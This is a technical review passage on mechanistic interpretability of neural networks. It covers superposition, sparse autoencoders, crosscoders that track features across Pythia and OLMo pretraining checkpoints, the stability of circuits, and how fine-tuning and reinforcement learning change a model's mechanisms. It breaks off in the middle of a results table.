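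The update rule for a single neuron also helps explain why neurons specialise. A ReLU neuron learns only from examples that already activate it, so two neurons that respond to different inputs receive different updates. But a privileged basis only allows features to align with individual neurons and does not guarantee that they will. After training on modular addition, almost every neuron responded to a single frequency, whereas in Kumar's two-input task many neurons responded to a mixture of both inputs.

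Changing the activation function can change how many neurons make sense to people. In a 2022 experiment published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an activation function called the softmax linear unit increased the fraction of neurons that appeared to match a human concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, examining neurons one by one will give a confusing picture. Researchers responded with sparse autoencoders, which attempt to reverse the compression. An autoencoder takes a list of activations x from a trained model and computes a much longer list f, then rebuilds x from it:

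f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + b)

rebuilt x = W₂f + c

The autoencoder's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, which keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. For a layer with 4,096 activations, an autoencoder eight times as wide has 32,768 candidate features.

The method has found many recognisable features, but it reconstructs activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Arora and colleagues list further problems. One broad feature can split into several narrow ones, and a specific feature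 can absorb some of the cases that a general one should cover. Researchers who study training also have to fit new autoencoders as the model changes, or use crosscoders, which are fitted to several checkpoints together.

Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also do well on the usual summary scores, so a high score alone is poor evidence that gradient descent created the features.

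### Neurons re-examined

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the score gap between the right and wrong verb forms, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activation.

About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions in the text as two, preserved nearly the whole gap, and removing just those neurons destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were about as small. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the activations before that matrix were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output. A better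 method of estimating each unit's effect eliminated the remaining difference in size between neuron and feature circuits.

In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues sorted 23 of them with clear descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The group for the general idea of a state had no effect on the top answer. These are strong causal results about particular tasks, but a neuron in a small circuit for one task could still do something unrelated on other texts.

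In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

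Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested how well single neurons detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The broadest claim against superposition comes from Cammarata, who helped establish the idea. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence for it. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes the neuron's response to a V shape that both share.

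Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. This comparison bears directly on training because it changes how the features develop while holding the number of neurons fixed. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger ones had a neuron for each kind. From the toy model, one would expect the smaller networks to mix more unrelated features instead. All these results depend on human judgements of whether a neuron is easy to interpret.

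Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

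Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The step from "iy" to "diy" fits the update rule well, since a neuron that detects "iy" is already active on "diy" and can learn from errors there. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

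The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish the passages that most strongly activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on borderline cases. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

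### Objections to the new evidence

Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one concept. Shone and Dunlap's figure measures something else, because a neuron can contribute two unrelated concepts at different times without ever contributing both at once.

Other researchers doubt that the neuron results make large models much easier to understand. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

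Scale is also a problem, because even if individual neurons were clear, there would be far too many for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

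The same study suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the router, which chooses the experts that process each token, sends each expert only certain kinds of tokens. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

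How well a neuron description performs also depends on the texts used to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposed testing descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on familiar text might fail on these. This matters to safety researchers because they most want to explain unexpected behaviour.

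### Neurons and the residual stream

The toy model may describe the residual stream better than it describes neurons. Like the toy model's hidden layer, the residual stream has no activation function acting on its individual coordinates. It also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 dimensions, and 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each write to it. At most 4,096 of those 458,752 neurons could have mutually perpendicular output vectors, which means many of the vectors must overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

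In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained models near full capacity to use compression similar to superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, mainly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference on any one feature is about 10/64, or 0.16. A neuron with a suitable threshold can ignore noise of that size. If the neurons' own activations were also in superposition, each layer would add more noise, and Linsefors doubts that correcting it would be worthwhile.

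Even the residual stream has some preferred axes, though nothing in the architecture favors any axis. Anthropic researchers reported this in 2023 in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and tentatively attributed it to the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so gradients of 1 and 0.1 on two parameters can produce steps of nearly equal size. Unlike plain gradient descent, this changes the direction of the update in a way that depends on the axes.

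## Language model pretraining: features tracked across checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text. To follow a feature through pretraining, researchers have to recognise it at different checkpoints, which is hard when a separate sparse autoencoder is fitted to each one. Each autoencoder orders its features differently, so feature 12 at one checkpoint does not correspond to feature 12 at the next.

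Matching features by direction is also unreliable. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out* that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn partly different features. A feature's direction can also rotate between checkpoints, so a feature that persists can look as if it disappeared and another replaced it.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary of features to several checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers and models. To apply it to training, researchers run every checkpoint on the same text and record the activations at one layer. Write aₜ(x) for the activations of checkpoint t on token x. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature activations f, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations separately:

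f(x) = ReLU(E₁a₁(x) + E₂a₂(x) + … + b)

rebuilt aₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + bₜ

Column i of Dₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. All checkpoints share the activation fᵢ, but each has its own direction for the feature. The crosscoder's training loss is the sum over all checkpoints of the squared reconstruction error plus, for each feature i, a penalty proportional to fᵢ times the length of the feature's direction.

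Suppose the word "people" has no effect on the activations at an early checkpoint but shifts them by 2 units along some direction at a late one. If fᵢ is 1 whenever the word occurs, directions of length 0 at the early checkpoint and 2 at the late one reconstruct its effect at both. A longer direction at the early checkpoint would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length therefore shows when a feature appears, grows or fades, and the angle between two checkpoints' directions shows how far it has rotated. Only the relative lengths matter, because doubling fᵢ and halving all its directions leaves the error and the penalty unchanged.

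Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation of the lengths in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from the activations when a given feature was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the feature's direction, so checkpoints with a longer direction generally represented the feature more clearly.

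### From word endings to grammatical classes

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Each dictionary had 16,384 features. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on subject-verb agreement and for changes in the activations. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed level until 286 billion.

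They measured a feature's importance by its indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb form drops when they set the feature's activation to zero. Doing this for every feature would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between zero and the actual activation. A feature's relative indirect effect at one checkpoint is its absolute effect there divided by the sum of its absolute effects at all the checkpoints compared. The table gives some of their results for Pythia.

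| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, agreement depended largely on features for particular words and word endings. Features for whole grammatical classes became important later, and they kept replacing one another after accuracy had levelled off. The trend was similar in OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens.

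The trend has exceptions, as the features specific to Pythia's last checkpoint also include two newline detectors, a first-name detector and one feature that the annotators could not interpret. Bayazit et al. wrote the descriptions themselves, though without seeing the importance scores, and described only the ten most important features at each checkpoint.

During BLOOM's pretraining, features specific to one language gave way to features shared across languages. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that responded only to English. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, accuracy hardly changed, but the most important agreement features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to overlap much more. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

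### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues sampled training more densely, using 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

They found two main kinds of feature. Initialisation features exist before training, mostly because even random weights carry information about which token is present. They weaken sharply around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training, and most of them last for over 60% of the checkpoints. Some appear abruptly and others gradually.

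Most features also rotated sharply around step 1,000, to nearly perpendicular directions, and much more slowly afterwards. Someone matching separate dictionaries by direction would therefore have lost track of most features just when they were changing most.

Before the turning point, the loss falls quickly although few new features form. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the model learning simple statistics, namely how common each token is and how often it follows the token before it. The model's predictions quickly came to match both distributions, and the loss approached the lowest value possible using only these statistics. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

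A second piece of evidence is the fraction of a dimension dedicated to each feature, which Elhage and colleagues used to find opposite pairs and pentagons. The sum over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the 768 available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features are squeezed together to make room for new ones. This evidence is weaker than the match with token statistics because the features here depend on the dictionary, while the toy model's features were known in advance.

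The turning point also appeared in two more training runs of the small Pythia model, in a GPT-2 model, and with a different text collection. Its timing is approximate because Pythia's public checkpoints skip from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features, with another language model scoring the complexity). Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features for repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, well after induction heads usually form (2 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 to 2,400 steps). A model may therefore have an ability before the corresponding feature appears.

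### The output matrix develops too

A model's last step is to turn its final hidden state h into a score for every token. The output matrix, also called the unembedding or readout, has one row w per token, and the token's score is h·w. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A model can therefore get better at a task because its hidden states improve, its output matrix improves, or both, and the outputs alone are not enough to tell which.

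Gradient descent moves each row in proportion to the average of (1 − p)h when its token comes next and −ph when it does not, where h is the hidden state and p is the probability the model gave that token. Tokens that occur in similar contexts follow similar hidden states, so their rows receive similar updates. Words such as "cat" and "dog" therefore get related rows without being labeled as animals.

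He and colleagues fitted crosscoders directly to the rows of the output matrix, which requires only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary. In three Pythia models, several kinds of change coincided between steps 512 and about 1,600. The rows also came to reflect word meaning. In the smallest model, they trained probes to recognise 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows. Median accuracy rose from 50% to 87%, and by step 1,000 the probes recognised every category better than chance. OLMo-2-7B's output matrix also changed most in the first few percent of training, but it was not statistically clear that the changes coincided in that model.

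Hidden states contained information about a task before the model's answers reflected it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Applying the output matrices of later intermediate checkpoints to the same hidden states did no better, so the delay cannot be due only to the output matrix learning slowly. The hidden states also had to change so that the difference between singular and plural lined up with the difference between the two verbs' rows in the output matrix.

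For next-token prediction in general, the output matrix did lag. Replacing Pythia-1B's matrix at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 reduced the loss by 1.5 with the hidden states unchanged.

To test the cause, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the output matrix's learning rate. When they raised this rate from a quarter of normal to four times normal, the typical feature in the matrix peaked at step 32 instead of step 128, and the outputs caught up with the hidden states sooner. Early loss was much lower, but final losses differed by at most 0.06. They trained each model only once. The effect may also be smaller in large models, because the output matrix makes up 42% of the parameters at this size, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

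### How much depends on the dictionary

A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints, but refitting it can produce different features. He et al. checked this with 21 dictionaries for the Pythia output matrices. In 20 of them, the main reorganisation fell in the same window. Different seeds also gave nearly the same shares of early, persistent and late features. But the share of features that fade early in Pythia-160M ranged from 7% to 46% when the dictionary's width or sparsity penalty changed. In Pythia-1B, that share fell from 24% to 0.02% when the dictionary left out the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the main reorganisation is therefore much more reliable than the timing of when individual features appear and fade.

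Dictionary size can even make features seem to appear and disappear. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one feature represented this concept, but larger dictionaries split it into more features over time. They saw this splitting mainly among features that are active very often. It could also explain some of the late features for repeated sequences.

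Dead features, which never become active, are a smaller problem. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues usually had fewer than 20 out of 16,384, although the number reached 425 for OLMo checkpoints very far apart in training. Reconstruction error matters more. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 at 286 billion. The larger increase means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 42%. The crosscoder therefore misses more of what the fully trained model uses than of what the early checkpoint uses, and the missing part could include new mechanisms.

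The length of a feature's direction is also an imperfect guide to what the feature does. Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The relative damage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their importance measure, but its correlation with relative length was only 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in crosscoders that span several layers of one model. The lengths were spread fairly evenly over the layers, but each feature depended on only one or two layers on average.

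A feature at one layer is only part of a mechanism. Ge and colleagues could disrupt or restore subject-verb agreement with a few dozen features. But in sentences like "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed the ball to", removing the top features made the model much worse at choosing "Mary", while keeping only those features did not restore its performance. Researchers have to follow the whole circuit to find out how a model does such a task.

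### Circuits that keep working while their parts change

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for the same kind of sentence in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, a second group uses this to steer later heads away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of "John".

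Individual heads changed roles during training. In the smallest of these models, one head began copying names at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. But Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the algorithm depended on the heads expected to perform it, and the results stayed stable and mostly above 50%. The circuit's parts appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes, and larger models generally had larger and more stable circuits. This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change, although the study covered only one task in one family of models.

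Later work found more change. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They tested neurons and attention heads with ablations and with interchange interventions, which replaced activations with those from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number, such as "key" instead of "keys".

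All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. The circuits then usually shrank, though unevenly. In Pythia-1B, getting at least half the effect in both tests required 42 neurons at the subject's position at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Two of the smaller models again needed many more neurons after spikes in their training loss.

The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb also changed. Pythia-1B first used two heads in its last layer, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. Many of the same neurons stayed in the circuit and switched from feeding a last-layer head to feeding the new one. This switch is easy because a new head can learn to read information that the neurons already write to the residual stream. Because the new head is in an earlier layer, neurons in later layers can process its output,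 which may be part of its advantage.

Yao and colleagues built a circuit from 18 neurons and this one head in the model at the end of training. Ablating it removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, and swapping in activations from the opposite sentence produced 83% of the full change. The circuit worked almost as well on natural sentences from Wikipedia. But Yao and colleagues chose some of its parts by hand, and it leaves out a weaker second route.

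A circuit can also become less necessary during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracks OLMo-2-1B on the task with "Mary" and "John". Necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, then dropped to between 9% and 13% after a short final stage with selected data and a falling learning rate. Backup components could explain this drop, so the model may not have adopted a new algorithm.

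By contrast, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found the same five induction heads in a 124-million-parameter model before and after a switch to a similar text collection. How long a circuit's parts last therefore seems to vary with the task, the model and the stage of training.

Attention heads also vary between training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared them across runs with different random initialisations. Heads in the middle layers differed most, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. Weight decay made the heads considerably more alike across runs.

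### Patterns familiar from small models

Language models learn token frequencies before they learn features of the context, much as deep linear networks learn the strongest components first. The resemblance is loose, because nobody has derived this order for language models from the data, as Saxe and colleagues did for linear networks. Simple features may come first partly because they are useful more often.

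A closer parallel is that both Pythia and networks learning parity make internal progress before their outputs improve. Pythia's hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects before its answers did, and networks learning parity build up weights on the relevant bits while the loss is flat.

Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking of the agreement circuit to the late stage of grokking in modular addition, when weight decay removes the parts of the network that the final algorithm does not need. But Pythia could already handle new sentences when its circuit began to shrink, so its generalisation was not delayed. The researchers do not know what causes the shrinking. They could not test the effect of weight decay because they studied models that others had already trained.

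The long plateaus and sudden drops in small models' loss are much harder to find in a language model's overall loss, which averages over a huge number of tasks. One exception is the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads formed.

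## Fine-tuning: new mechanisms or old ones adjusted

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on far less data and with a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than in the original training. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant or to make a model better at mathematics. Gradient descent can reduce the new loss in three ways. It can strengthen an existing circuit, so that the same components do the same job more accurately. It can make a small addition that changes how the network uses a circuit's result while the circuit keeps running. Or it can build a new circuit for something the original network did not compute.

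All three can produce the same outputs. Suppose a network that can count the a's in a string is fine-tuned to output the number of b's. If every training string has one more b than a, the network can learn to count b's, or it can count the a's and add one.

### Counting a's and adding one

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran this experiment on small transformers. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about a's and 0.1% were about b's. After fine-tuning on strings with one more b than a, the models counted b's well only in strings with this pattern.

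The fine-tuned models still had the old ability to count a's. When Jain and colleagues removed the 5 to 15 neurons that most interfered with it, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the activations. They call the removable part a wrapper.

They also retrained the models on the old task and measured how quickly the ability came back. Models that had rarely seen b's in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps, and models that had seen them often needed 100 to 1,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so the pruning result is better evidence for the models that had rarely seen b's.

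A test on short children's stories gave a similar result. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%. Thirty steps of retraining raised it to 56%, compared with 31% for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples.

The counting experiment favours wrappers because a pattern in the data let models use the old ability as a shortcut. When that pattern sometimes failed and the learning rate was ten times higher, models with almost no earlier training on b's learned to count them.

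### The same circuit with more heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. Its prompt listed the locations of seven objects, such as "The apple is in Box F", and the model had to complete "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy. Some heads compute the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object.

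Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic did better at this task, although their fine-tuning did not include it. The table shows the results when Prakash and colleagues kept only the original 72 heads and set every other head to its average activation.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
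| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, small add-on matrices only | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

In the arithmetic models, the original heads account for a little under half of the 16-point gain. A new search in these models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original heads and performed the same functions. Copying the activations of the object-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, so the two models must represent this information in compatible ways.

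This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the circuit stayed the same, because more than half of the heads in the larger circuits were not in Llama-7B's circuit. Some of them may have contributed in Llama-7B too, but too little to pass the 1% threshold for inclusion.

### Comparing a base model with its chat version

Circuit studies cover one task at a time, but a crosscoder can compare two models' features across many kinds of text. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layer of both Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They counted a feature as chat-only if its vector in the base model was at most a fifth as long as its vector in the chat model.

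The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them also helped explain the base model's activations. One cause is the penalty on the length of each direction. Suppose a feature shifts the chat model's activations by 1 and the base model's by 0.1, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times the length. The best lengths are then 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature appears to be chat-only even though both models have it.

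Minder and colleagues avoided most of these errors by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The remaining chat-only features included detectors for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% were active mainly on the markers between conversation turns.

Minder and colleagues tested the features' effects by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the chat model's later layers. In the first few tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish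 a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all weight matrices and were close to full rank. Repeating the reinforcement learning on only the weights that had changed gave almost the same model.

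The number of weights that change during fine-tuning seems to depend more on the source of the answers than on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers left about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

Much of this apparent inactivity is due to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look the same afterwards. Models usually run on 16-bit numbers, and rounding to 16 bits erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003. A 32-bit copy of the weights keeps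 track of these small steps, and the change shows up in the 16-bit weight after roughly 26 steps in the same direction.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted again with a test suited to these numbers and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged. With a higher learning rate, most of the unchanged weights did change. But rounding doesn't explain why separate runs on one base model change many of the same weights. Across five runs with different data and algorithms, the weights changed by both runs in a pair made up about 58% of those changed by either run, compared with about 43% expected by chance. This agreement disappeared when Zhu and colleagues rotated the weight matrices in a way that preserved the model's function. The locations of the changes therefore depend on how the base model's weights are arranged, and reveal little about which computation changed.

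Runs can also change the same weights in different directions. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights but are perpendicular. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from separate supervised fine-tuning runs share main directions, while those from separate reinforcement learning runs do not.

### Small weight changes can have large effects

Even an exact count of changed weights would not measure how much the mechanism changed. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score minus the second's is the sum of 1,000 weights of typical size 0.3. If the sum is 5, softmax gives the first position 99.3% of the attention. Lowering every weight by 0.01, about 3% of the typical size, reduces the sum to −5, and the second position now gets 99.3%. Every circuit that relies on the head then receives information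 from a different position.

Large weight changes can also leave a network's mechanisms unchanged. For example, if you double the incoming weights of every ReLU neuron and halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function with the same neurons in the same roles.

### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, the linear formula that approximates lazy training may describe it too, with the fixed features taken from the pretrained network instead of a randomly initialized one. Halving the weight change should then halve its effect on the output, and the effects of two weight changes should add up.

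Yang and Hu's result that pretraining is useless with a fixed kernel does not apply here, because their kernel comes from the random initial weights. Jain and colleagues say that most kernel-based theory of fine-tuning rests on strong assumptions, and name work by Malladi and colleagues (2023) as a notable exception.

A connection whose output is the product of two equal weights shows where the approximation works. For each desired change in output, the table gives the weight change calculated from the linear formula and the output change it actually produces.

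| Starting weights | Wanted output change | Recommended change per weight | Actual output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 11.25 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.6 | 30 | 900.6 |

The formula is accurate for a small adjustment to a strong connection and off by 25% when the connection's output doubles. It is useless for a connection that barely exists, because almost all of the output comes from the product of the two weight changes, which the formula leaves out. A near-linear approximation can therefore describe how fine-tuning strengthens circuits or uses their results in new ways, but not how a circuit with several dependent parts forms from almost nothing.

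Small weight changes don't guarantee linearity either. For the attention head above, the linear formula predicts that attention to the first position falls from 99.3% to 93%, but it actually falls to 0.7%.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ways of reasoning?

The main dispute is about reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@k much more at k = 1 than at large k.

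Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained model did. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

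Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found that most of it was valid, so the base models were not just guessing. The base model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every k.

Other experiments found gains that last at large k. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed the pattern A/B + C, and every longer pattern built on it, from the training problems. The model learned to use these patterns anyway, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could write them but almost never did for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. *Revisiting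 Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training expanded the set of logic puzzles that models with 7 and 32 billion parameters could solve. On competition mathematics, however, only the larger model stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

The model's earlier training may explain the disagreement. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when the model had first learned each skill separately. When the model had already practised the combinations, the advantage from reinforcement learning disappeared by 32 attempts.

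In *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, a rotation and a change to the first digit, and then had to carry out two to four operations in a row. Some were also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning.

| Model and earlier training | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
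| Qwen3-1.7B, operations only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
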